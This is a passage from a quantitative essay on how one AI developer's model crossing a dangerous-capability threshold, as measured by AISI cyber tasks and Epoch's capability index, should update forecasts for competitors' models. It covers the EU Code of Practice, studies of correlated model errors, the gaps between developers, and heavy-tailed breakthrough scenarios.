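Time horizons measure something closer to the danger itself, though the estimate for any one model can be very uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated from METR's results that time horizons on software tasks, measured as the length of task that leading models complete 80% of the time, had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024.

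This agrees well with the general index. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every 4.3 months.

For cyber, AISI has its own set of tasks, in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of them and relied on expert estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* records how the estimate has changed:

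| When AISI made the estimate | Doubling time for cyber tasks | Growth over a year at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

Then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did far better than either rate predicted. AISI did not know whether this was an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

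It was also hard to measure how far above the trend they were. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit on how much text it could process. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used a wider set of cyber benchmarks, some of which were still hard for these models. It put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

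Something similar had happened in late 2024, when OpenAI's first reasoning models broke the trend in general capability. The company's o1 model, released that December, has an ECI of 142.7, above the 90% interval of about 129 to 139 that Epoch's line for non-reasoning models gives for that date. The interval misses o1 even though Epoch fitted the line later, with data that no forecaster had at the time. Such intervals assume that models will keep scattering around the same straight line, so they are too narrow if the line can change.

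After a break, we should take seriously both the old trend and a new one. Suppose our estimate of the shared level was −6 with τ = 4, as in the main example. Two models then beat the trend, and we think it equally likely that the old estimate still holds and that the shared level is 6 points higher, at 0. Our best guess is now halfway between, at −3. Its variance is the old variance plus a term for not knowing which trend is right:

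new τ² = 16 + (0.5 × 0.5 × 6²) = 16 + 9 = 25

So τ rises from 4 to 5. (Two overlapping bell curves don't add up to an exact bell curve, but with these numbers they come close.) The update weight rises from 0.39 to 0.5, so we will learn more about the other developers from the next developer's result than we would have before the break.

If another developer's model now crosses with a score of 2, the chance that an untested run crosses rises from 32% to 46%. These figures are higher than the original 14% and 29% mostly because m is higher. If we had widened τ but left m at −6, the chance would have risen from 17% to 35%. The even split between the two trends and the 6-point gap are both judgements. Someone who considered Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 unusual models would change m and τ by less.

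### Using the same result twice

All of this assumes that we set m and τ without using the model that crossed. It is easy to break this assumption by accident, because the published trend may already include the new model by the time anyone does the calculation. For example, AISI puts METR's doubling time at 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. An analyst who used the 4-month trend as the prior and then treated Mythos Preview's result as new evidence would count that result twice.

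The damage would be small here because one extra model changes the trend only slightly. AISI likewise found that its February estimate of 4.7 months stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. But the damage could be much larger with few models or a very surprising score.

If we used the updated estimate in our main example as a prior and applied the same score of 2 again, the untested run's chance would rise from 29% to 38%. That would be correct if two separate developers had each reported a score of 2, but it is wrong when only one has.

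The simplest protection is to use a forecast made before the announcement. Epoch's prediction intervals, for example, are based on data from 1 September 2026, so the scores of models first tested after that date can't have affected them. The current version of the index wouldn't work as well, even with the new model's entry deleted, because Epoch fits all the scores together, and adding one model can slightly change the values of others whose data have stayed the same.

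A saved forecast can still be out of date if new evidence arrived before the test result. If the developer had published the model's ordinary benchmark scores a month before its cyber results, those scores should already have changed what we expected from the cyber test and from other developers' models. We should then count as the surprise only the further change in our expectations that the cyber result causes.

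## How alike different developers' training runs are

How surprising a crossing is depends on what we expected beforehand. How much that surprise should change what we expect of another developer's model depends on how alike the two training runs are. The calculation describes this with σ, the spread between developers, which we have to estimate from past models. Researchers have measured several kinds of likeness between models, but most don't bear directly on whether a model is over a threshold, so it is easy to use the wrong evidence when estimating σ.

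### When runs are comparable

The calculation assumes the runs are exchangeable, which depends on what we know about them and doesn't require them to be similar. Two developers' runs can be exchangeable even if we know they use different training data, as long as we can't tell whose data is better.

Exchangeability fails when we learn something that makes us expect a more or less capable model from a particular run, such as how much compute it is using. We should also expect less of a model that has finished pretraining but not reinforcement learning, at least if we are asking what it can do today. Some information matters only for one kind of danger. We should expect more cyber ability from a model trained on thousands of hacking exercises than from another model with the same general scores, and less biological ability from a model whose developer removed papers on dangerous viruses from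 the training data.

We can usually give the unusual run its own m, as we did for developers with different records. Suppose we think filtering out the virus papers lowers a model's biological ability by 5 points, so that m for this run is −11 instead of −6. The update weight is still 0.39, and a competitor's score of 2 still raises our estimate by 3.1 points. But the chance that the filtered model is over the threshold rises only from 2.6% to 6%, while for an ordinary run it rises from 14% to 29%. These numbers are illustrative. In practice we would be unsure how much ability the filter removes, so we would need a wider curve for that run.

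### A written rule for carrying findings between models

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out when a developer may rely on one model's safety assessment in dealing with another. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted it to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The first model must be a "safe reference model", which means that either it was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or its developer has completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and reported to the EU's AI Office. There must also be no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable.

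Another model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets these conditions:

- The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks. The developer may disregard a negligible measurement error, or a small gain that does not materially increase the risk.
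- The developer knows of no difference in the model's design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that is likely to make the risk materially greater, and has no other good reason to think it is.

The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement error and missing information. A model that qualifies doesn't need independent outside evaluators, and its developer doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or meet every requirement it had skipped for the dependent model.

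Few companies can use this rule. The Code is voluntary, and its safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. When the chairs drafted it, they assumed there were about 5 to 15 such companies, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

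A signatory also needs "sufficient visibility" into the reference model. Under the Code, a company counts as having this for its own models. It counts as having it for another company's model only if it has all the information needed to do the full assessment itself, including the model's weights. Competitors seldom have that about each other's best models, so companies will mostly use the rule to apply findings from one of their own models to another. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the Code, gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, three sizes of Anthropic's Claude, at the same time and can show that Opus is safe.

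The Code requires much less similarity when the news is bad. A serious incident involving a "similar model" is a reason for a developer to reassess its own, and a similar model is one that the developer assumes, based on whatever public or private information it has, to have materially similar abilities and tendencies. A competitor's model can therefore qualify even if the developer has never seen its weights. The looser requirement makes sense if missing a danger is worse than doing an unnecessary check. A crossing is not an incident, so this provision would not apply to one directly. But developers must also update a model's safety report when new developments suggest that the assessment behind it is materially inaccurate, and a competitor's unexpected crossing could be such a development.

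### Why some models score higher than others

The Code asks whether two particular models are alike. To estimate σ, we need to know how much models differ in general, and how much of that depends on who made them. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects, with the compute that went into training them. Their regression is

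log-odds of the score = constant + β × log(compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, after a correction for guessing. The period effect is how much better models do in a later period with the same compute. Mertens and colleagues treat it as technical progress that all developers share. The company effect is how much better one company's models do than other companies' models from the same period with the same compute. This is the "secret sauce" of the title, and could come from better data or engineering, for example. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

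Mertens and colleagues then divided the differences between the models' scores among these sources:

| Source of the differences | Share, all 809 models |
| --- | --- |
| Training compute | 32% |
| Shared progress | about 7% |
| Company | 14% |
| The individual model | 47% |

The shares depend on which models one includes. Among major developers alone, compute explains 45%. The company's share reaches 34% in one sample, although the paper's introduction gives a range of only 14% to 18%.

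Companies can differ greatly in how much they get from the same compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that a small developer would need about 60 times Microsoft's compute to get the same results, but only 2.3 times that of DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The companies most likely to cross a danger threshold look more alike. The study's regression coefficients imply factors of about 6 for Google, 9 for Anthropic, 10 for OpenAI and 13 for xAI, which are within roughly a factor of two of one another. These estimates are too uncertain to show which of the four is the most efficient.

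Models from the same company also differ a lot. After adjusting for compute, period and company, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. The offset δ in our calculation therefore has to include the luck and choices of a particular run as well as the company's general quality. We can partly predict the company's contribution from its earlier models, as we did for xAI, and include it in m. The run's own contribution stays in σ, and it was the largest share of all in the Mertens study.

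These figures are a rough guide at best. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which now lead the field, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. For some large closed models, they relied on an outside website's guesses about training compute, though they got similar results without those models. And a benchmark of academic questions may not show how much developers differ in a dangerous skill.

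### Why shared progress looks small

The percentages describe what makes models different from one another, and progress that every developer shares creates differences only between models of different dates. The 7% for shared progress therefore doesn't show that developers have little in common, or that one model's crossing can't tell us much about the rest.

Suppose ten developers all adopt a newly published training method, and it raises each model's score by 10 points. The method explains none of the differences between the ten models, because they all gained the same amount. But if we had expected a gain of only 2 points and one developer's test suggests a gain of 10, we should raise our estimates for the other nine models too, because they were trained with the same method.

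Mertens and colleagues found that, by late 2024, shared progress let a model match an earlier one with 7.5 times less compute. At equal compute, that progress is enough to raise a score of 50% to about 67%.

Developers also share much of what the regression attributes to compute. The training compute of the best-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period. If competitors' compute is growing at a similar pace, much of the resulting gain belongs in μ, the shared level, even though the table lists it under compute.

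The percentages in the table aren't estimates of τ either. τ measures how unsure we were about the shared level on the day of the test, so it is small even after a large rise if everybody predicted that rise, and it might be large after a small rise that nobody could predict.

Mertens and colleagues also report that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. This figure describes how the best model of a period reached its score, so it does not show that any two frontier models with equal compute will be nearly equal. The share rose from 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best-scoring model of the earliest period, to 88% for GPT-4.5, the best of the last. Their sample of 61 larger models from major developers is a better guide to the differences between models. In that sample, compute, period and company together explained 61% of the differences, and the remaining 39% was specific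 to individual models.

### The correlation that sets the update

When one developer's model is more or less capable than we expected for its date and compute, we need to know whether other developers' models tend to differ from our expectations in the same direction. We can express this as a correlation, ρ (rho), which is 0 if two models' departures from expectation are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

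In our calculation, the capabilities of two developers' models have a covariance of τ² and a variance of τ² + σ² each, so the correlation between them is

ρ = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

The update weight is this correlation multiplied by a factor for the quality of the test:

w = ρ × (τ² + σ²) ÷ (τ² + σ² + s²)

In the main example, ρ is 16 ÷ 32 = 0.5 and the factor for the test is 32 ÷ 41 = 0.78, so their product is 0.39, as before. In the table, our total uncertainty about an untested run stays the same, and only the part that developers share changes. As before, the numbers are illustrative and the tested model scores 2.

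| Correlation between developers' departures (ρ) | Update weight | Untested run's chance before | Chance after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 14% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 14% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 14% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 14% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.78 | 14% | 54% |

With the same prior and the same test, the answer ranges from 14% to 54% depending on ρ, so a good estimate of ρ would be very useful. The regression by Mertens and colleagues does not supply one, because it compares each model with a pattern fitted afterwards to all the models, including that one. The fit therefore absorbs some of the similarity we want to measure. If every developer did better than expected in the same year, the fitted effect for that year would be higher, and the models would seem to match the pattern.

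To estimate ρ, a researcher would need forecasts made in advance. For each of several dates, she would record how far each developer's next model landed above or below its forecast, then check whether these errors were correlated across developers. The main difficulty is that she would have few results. With eight pairs of models, a measured correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.9, which is too wide for the estimate to be of much use.

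There is some anecdotal evidence that ρ is above zero. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both did better than the cyber trend predicted, though GPT-5.5 did so by less. That is one pair of models, and people noticed it because it was striking, so we shouldn't estimate ρ from it.

### Benchmarks that rise together

Researchers have published other correlations that are easy to confuse with ρ. Epoch AI, for example, measured how closely pairs of benchmarks agree in how they rank models by score. The median rank correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

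This supports using a model's general scores to predict a dangerous ability that nobody has tested. It doesn't show how close two developers are, because the rankings could be the same on every benchmark even if one developer were far ahead on all of them.

The figure of 0.73 may also be too high for our purpose. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Similarly, among children aged 5 to 15, taller children tend to read better because height and reading ability both increase with age, but among ten-year-olds height hardly predicts reading ability. When one model crosses a threshold, we want to know about other models released around the same time, and the correlation among those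 is probably lower.

A further analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, used principal component analysis to look for patterns in the scores. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the one that captures the most of what is left. A single general ability captured about half of the variation. The next pattern was only borderline significant. Models that were high on it did well at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so the analyst called it "Claudiness".

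"Claudiness" is the tendency of Claude models to do better at some skills, and worse at others, than their general scores predict. If one company's models are unusually good at the skill a threshold concerns, then one of them crossing it should raise our estimates for competitors' models by less than those models' general scores would suggest.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Models from different companies also tend to give the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong answer. They used two public leaderboards:

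| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Pairs of models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed somewhat more often than other pairs. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for company and architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They used their own measure, which takes into account the probability a model gives to each answer.

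Some of this agreement could come from the questions, since two models with little else in common may both choose an especially tempting wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to allow for this in a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting the wrong answers were, and counted only agreement beyond what this would explain. On average, some agreement remained.

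Tieman and Markou also wanted to know which pairs of models would fail together. They collected the models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a file-compression program could save by storing two models' replies together, which is more when the replies share patterns. Pairs whose replies had less in common by this measure shared fewer errors on the benchmarks (a partial rank correlation of −0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to −0.12). This held after adjusting for the models' capability and for how similar the replies were in meaning. Even the least similar fifth of pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

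These results make it more plausible that developers' models are variations on a common type, which is a reason to expect ρ to be above zero. But we can't use the measured agreement as a value for ρ. Suppose one model gets 90% of questions right and another gets 40%, and whenever both are wrong they choose the same answer. Their errors agree perfectly, yet one model may be well over a threshold and the other well under it. Goel and colleagues adjust for accuracy so that highly accurate models don't look alike merely because both are usually right. That is correct for their purpose, but it removes the difference in capability, which is what we need to know.

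### How developers come to build similar models

Knowing why models are alike helps us judge which training runs a crossing is evidence about. One reason is that developers use the same published methods. Mertens and colleagues' example of shared progress is the transformer, the design that developers across the field now use. If a model crossed because of a published method, any competitor that has had time to adopt the method may have a similar model. If it crossed because of something the company kept secret, the gain is part of that company's offset until others discover or copy it.

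Some developers start from the same weights. Mertens and colleagues could trace 770 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard to 211 base models, which other people had trained further or adapted. These are mostly openly available models, and the largest companies generally train their own. σ should be much smaller for two models built on the same base than for two trained separately.

Outsiders can't always see such a connection. In the Helm data, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Distillation, which xAI's risk policy describes as a quick way to reproduce advanced capabilities, could also make one company's model resemble another's without any announcement.

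Developers may also build similar models because they want the same customers. An Epoch AI analyst considers two explanations for why models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. One underlying ability may improve everything (the "deep" world). Or the skills may be unrelated, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all (the "contingent" world). Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The analyst sees a little evidence for the contingent world in Anthropic's models, which did not turn out to be exceptional at advanced mathematics after the company concentrated on coding agents.

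This disagreement affects how much we can infer about other models from one model's crossing. In a deep world, a competitor's model with the same general ability probably has the dangerous skill too. In a contingent world, whether it has the skill depends on whether the competitor did the same work. That is quite likely if the skill is close to something customers pay for, as hacking is to programming, but less likely if few customers want it.

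### Skills that depend on targeted training

If a dangerous skill depends on training aimed at it, each run needs a second offset for that skill alone, in addition to its general one. Some evidence suggests that specialised skills vary more. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on a set of difficult mathematics problems, the gap in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles of models rose from 41-fold to 186-fold, and they suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. Suppose the second offset in our example has a standard deviation of 4, the same as the general one. Its variance of 16 is added to the denominator of the update weight, which falls from 16 ÷ 41 = 0.39 to 16 ÷ 57 = 0.28. The crossing now raises the untested run's chance of being over the threshold from 19% to 28%, instead of from 14% to 29%. The final chance is almost the same, but less of it comes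 from the crossing and more from not knowing what the other developer has trained its model to do.

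## How the margin and the gap between developers set the size of the update

Nobody has measured ρ, but several organisations have measured how far apart developers are at a given date. Those gaps put rough limits on σ. They also help estimate when a developer will cross the threshold, because a model under it today may have a successor that passes it within months.

### The measured gaps

Most published figures compare closed models, which are available only through the developer's own service, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI compared the best of each on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found that the open models were 8 ECI points behind on average (90% interval: 7 to 11), or four months. It had found a gap of about 7 points, or three months, from January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI also found that the best Chinese models had trailed the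 best American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, and by 7 months on average.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* has the best figures for a dangerous skill. The leading open models of spring and summer 2026 were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-to-7-month range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best models of February. On simulated company networks, where a model has to complete a long attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it has few such networks.

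In general ability, GLM-5.2 was seven or eight months behind the frontier. Its ECI of 152.0 falls between those of the record-setting models of October and November 2025. Anyone who used that lag to estimate its lag on short cyber tasks would have been wrong by three or four months.

We can convert each developer's ECI scores into time, at about 15 points a year, to find its smallest and largest lag behind the frontier trend between spring 2024 and February 2026. A negative lag means the developer was ahead of the trend.

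| Developer | Smallest lag (months) | Largest lag (months) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | −1.6 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 | 7.2 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 11.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| Alibaba | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| Mistral | 4.6 | 17.8 |
| Meta | 5.0 | 19.5 |

Much of each range comes from release timing. A developer's lag grows by a month for every month it releases nothing, then drops on the day it releases a model that catches up. Anthropic's largest and smallest lags both date from February 2025, the month it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

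### Why the same gap can be four months or eight

At 15 points a year, a gap of 8 points should take 6.4 months to close, but Epoch's figure is four months. The difference comes from Epoch's rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch recalculates the index many times on resampled benchmark scores, and counts the open model as level with an earlier closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, so an open model can count as level even when its best estimate is lower. When Epoch requires the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grows to six months, close to the expected 6.4.

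Epoch compared countries using a different rule, which treats two models as level if their scores are within one point. This probably helps explain why Chinese models come out seven months behind and open models only three or four, although nearly all the leading Chinese models are open. The two comparisons also cover different periods.

The choice of benchmarks can matter even more. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about 8 months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, it looked about 2 months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some were not public, so developers had less opportunity to train for them. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that its own estimate of the gap may therefore be too small.

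There is also more than one way to turn scores into a date. The commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, tried several on Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026:

| Method | Kimi K3's lag (months) |
| --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis index, compared with the nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, distance between trend lines | 2.9 |
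| ECI, compared with the nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| ECI, distance between trend lines | 6.1 |

More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent and coding tasks, which suit Kimi K3. Comparisons between Kimi K3 and its nearest neighbours depend on when a few companies happened to release models. Trend lines reduce the effect of release timing, but they also obscure a real jump.

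All of these lags measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. An authority that has just learned of a crossing wants to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scaling01's trend lines project a wait of 11 months (range roughly 9 to 14) before a Chinese model reaches the same ECI. That is almost twice the backward-looking lag of 6.1 months, partly because Mythos Preview was so far above the trend. These are one commentator's projections, and they use an estimated score for Mythos Preview, which had no official one.

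### From a gap to σ

We need gaps in points to estimate σ, because a gap in months depends on all these choices. But an average gap of 8 points between open and closed models does not mean that σ is 8.

Epoch's 8-point gap is between the best models of two groups, and we know beforehand which group will be behind. We should therefore account for it in m, as we did with xAI's record, by giving an open-weight developer a starting estimate 8 points lower. If we also raised σ, we would count the gap twice. If 8 points were instead the average distance between two developers picked at random, it would imply a σ of about 7, because the average distance between two independent, normal offsets is about 1.13 times σ.

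A better method is to take each developer's best released model on one date and calculate how much the scores vary. On 2 August 2026, the scores in Epoch AI's table were:

| Developer | Best ECI |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 162.5 |
| OpenAI | 161.7 |
| Moonshot | 157.3 |
| Alibaba | 156.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 154.6 |
| DeepSeek | 154.4 |
| Meta | 154.3 |
| xAI | 153.9 |
| Z.ai | 152.0 |

The standard deviation is 4.3 points for the five American companies and 3.6 for all nine. If we remove a measurement error of about 1.8 points, σ is about 3.9 for the American companies and 3.1 for all nine. Adding the Chinese companies lowers the spread because they are in the same range as Google, Meta and xAI. The American lead on that date came from the other two American companies.

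These figures are probably too high for a run that has just finished. Google's best score came from a February model, so part of its shortfall was due to the model's age. The smallest lags in the earlier table are from days when a developer's model was new. Converted back to points, those lags have a standard deviation of 1.7 among the first four developers and 2.9 among all eight. These two figures are probably too low, because they compare each company on its best day in nearly two years.

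Gaps between released models can also be a poor guide to untested runs, because those runs include models that nobody outside the company has used. On 23 April 2026, OpenAI's best released model was 5.8 points ahead of the best Anthropic model in Epoch's table. But Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two weeks earlier without releasing it to the public, and scaling01 estimates its ECI at 161 (90% interval: 158 to 166). By that estimate, the companies' best models were much closer together than their best released models.

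A σ of 2 to 4 points seems reasonable for general ability among the leading developers. It should be higher for a skill that depends on targeted training. Adding the second offset from the end of the last section, also with a standard deviation of 4, would raise σ from 4 to 5.7. A σ of 8 is higher than any of these scores support, and I would use it only for an unusual skill or a group of developers we know very little about.

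With an s of 1.8 and a τ of 2, which is near the top of the range consistent with Epoch's trend, the formula gives an update weight w of 0.36 if σ is 2 and 0.17 if σ is 4. Both are lower than the 0.39 in our main example, because we already know a good deal about the general level from the trend. For a dangerous skill whose trend has recently broken, τ and the update weight would be higher.

### The margin and the spread together

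The next table varies σ and the margin in the main example (m = −6, τ = 4 and s = 3). All its numbers are illustrative. The threshold is 0, so the margin equals the score.

| Spread between developers (σ) | Untested run's chance before | After a margin of 2 | After a margin of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 9% | 32% | 70% |
| 4 | 14% | 29% | 46% |
| 8 | 25% | 30% | 35% |

After a margin of 2, the three final chances are almost the same, but they result from very different updates. If σ is 2, the crossing raises our estimate of the untested run by 4.4 points and multiplies the odds by 4.7. If σ is 8, it raises the estimate by only 1.4 points and multiplies the odds by 1.3. In that case, most of the final 30% chance was there before anyone tested a model, because some developers in such a varied group were already likely to be far above the rest.

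Suppose an authority stops every run that has at least a 28% chance of being over the threshold. If σ is 8, the crossing raises the untested run's chance from just under 28% to just over it, so the authority should have been nearly ready to act the day before. If σ is 2, the authority had little reason to act until the result came in.

The three cases give very different chances when the margin is wide. With a margin of 8, the chance is 70% if developers are close together and 35% if they are far apart. A disagreement about σ can therefore change the conclusion after a wide crossing, even if it would make little difference after a narrow one.

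### Why the margin matters only through the surprise

We use the threshold only in the last step of the calculation, as in the first worked example. If we change only the threshold, the margin changes but our estimate of the other model stays the same.

Suppose a second company has a stricter policy, with its threshold at −3 on the same scale. The tested model's score of 2 is over that threshold by 5 instead of 2, but the wider margin adds no information about the model, so our estimate for the untested run is still −2.9. Learning the score raises the untested run's chance of being over the stricter threshold from 30% to 51%, compared with 14% to 29% for the original one. The chances are higher for the stricter threshold because −3 is easier to reach.

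An announcement that a model "far exceeded" a threshold may mean only that the developer set the threshold low. To use the announcement to judge untested models, an outsider needs to know what people who followed the field had expected the model to score.

### When a wider margin means a smaller update

So far, the update has grown in proportion to the surprise because we have used a normal curve for the offsets, with the same σ however extreme the result. A normal curve assigns almost no probability to a company discovering something its competitors lack and jumping far ahead of them.

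We can allow for a breakthrough by assuming that each developer has a 90% chance of an ordinary offset, with a standard deviation of 4, and a 10% chance of a breakthrough, with a standard deviation of 20. The update weight is 16 ÷ 41 = 0.39 with an ordinary offset and 16 ÷ 425 = 0.04 with a breakthrough. An ordinary offset makes a surprise of 8 quite likely and one of 26 almost impossible, while a breakthrough makes both fairly likely. Once a score arrives, we use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that it came from a breakthrough, and we average the two updates using that probability.

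| Margin | Surprise | Probability of a breakthrough | Rise in the estimate for others | Rise if breakthroughs were impossible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8 | 7% | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 14 | 23% | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| 14 | 20 | 74% | 2.6 | 7.8 |
| 20 | 26 | 98% | 1.1 | 10.1 |

The update is largest at a margin of 8 or 9 and shrinks at larger margins. A margin of 20 is so extreme that it looks like one developer's own advance, so it tells us less about the others than a margin of 2 would. If we allow the second developer the same 10% chance of a breakthrough, its untested run starts with a 17% chance of being over the threshold. That chance rises to 29% after a margin of 2 and 40% after a margin of 8, but only to 22% after a margin of 20. The simpler model would have given 79% after a margin of 20.

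Statisticians have long known about this effect. A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve. Dawid (1973), in *Posterior Expectations for Large Observations*, showed that as a single observation becomes more extreme, the estimate can return to where it was before the observation, if the observation's own variation has heavier tails than the prior. O'Hagan (1979), in *On Outlier Rejection Phenomena in Bayes Inference*, worked out which distributions lead an analysis to discount an outlier in this way. They include Student's t distribution but not the normal distribution. In our example, the update never quite disappears, because breakthroughs also follow a normal curve, though a very wide one.

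The conclusion depends on whether the heavy tail is in the offsets or in the shared level. Suppose offsets are always ordinary and the 10% chance is of a jump in the shared level, which makes τ 20 instead of 4. A newly published training method could cause such a jump. The probability of a jump after each score is the same as in the table, since the total variance is the same. But the jump now affects every developer, so margins of 2, 8, 14 and 20 raise the estimate for other developers by 3.4, 7.2, 15.9 and 24.2 points.

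A margin of 20 could thus mean a rise of 1 point or 24, and we cannot tell which from the score. If we gave each kind of jump a 5% chance, the average rise would be 12.7 points, but the actual rise would probably be close to 1 or 24. Finding out whether the developer used a published method or a secret one would help much more than a more exact score.

It is hard to say how often one company gets far ahead. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since GPT-4 lost it in February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Long leads have become rare, which is a reason to keep the probability of a breakthrough low. But a short lead doesn't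 prove that the advance was shared from the start, because competitors may have copied it quickly.

### Putting a date on the estimate

A statement such as "the competitor has a 29% chance of being over the threshold" is incomplete without a date, because the competitor will usually have a more capable model a few months later. People may also find better ways to use a finished model, even though its weights stay the same.

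To include time, let m(t) be our best guess, before the test, at the capability of a new model finished at date t. If the first developer finished its model at t₁ and we want an estimate for a competitor's model finished at t₂, the formula becomes

new mean = m(t₂) + w(y₁ − m(t₁))

We compare the model's score with the score we expected for the date it was finished, which may be well before it was announced. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but its staff had been using a version since 24 February, according to scaling01, who is not certain that it was the same version. At 14 ECI points a year, the frontier rises by 1.6 points in those six weeks. If the February version was the final one, an analyst who compared it with expectations for April would underestimate the surprise by that amount, and competitors would have had six more weeks to improve their models before the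 announcement.

For illustration, we assume that capability in our example rises by 14 points a year for every developer, the same rate as the ECI frontier. The table gives the chance that a developer's newest model is over the threshold, first for a comparable developer and then for one we expected to be 8 points behind, like the open-weight developers in Epoch's comparison. The first number in each cell is our estimate without the crossing, and the second is our estimate after a score of 2.

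| Months after the crossing | Comparable developer | Developer 8 points behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 14% → 29% | 0.7% → 1.6% |
| 3 | 33% → 55% | 3% → 7% |
| 6 | 57% → 79% | 11% → 22% |
| 12 | 92% → 99% | 50% → 73% |

The crossing raises our estimate for a competitor's newest model by 3.1 points, as much as 2.7 months of progress would. For the comparable developer, three months of waiting raises the chance by more than the crossing did. An authority that leaves a run alone because the chance is only 29% should therefore plan to look again soon.

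The table assumes that progress is steady and that we know its rate. If we were unsure of the rate, the curve would widen with time and the chances for later dates would move towards 50%. The table also assumes that developers keep releasing models. A developer that has paused training will stay at its current level of capability.

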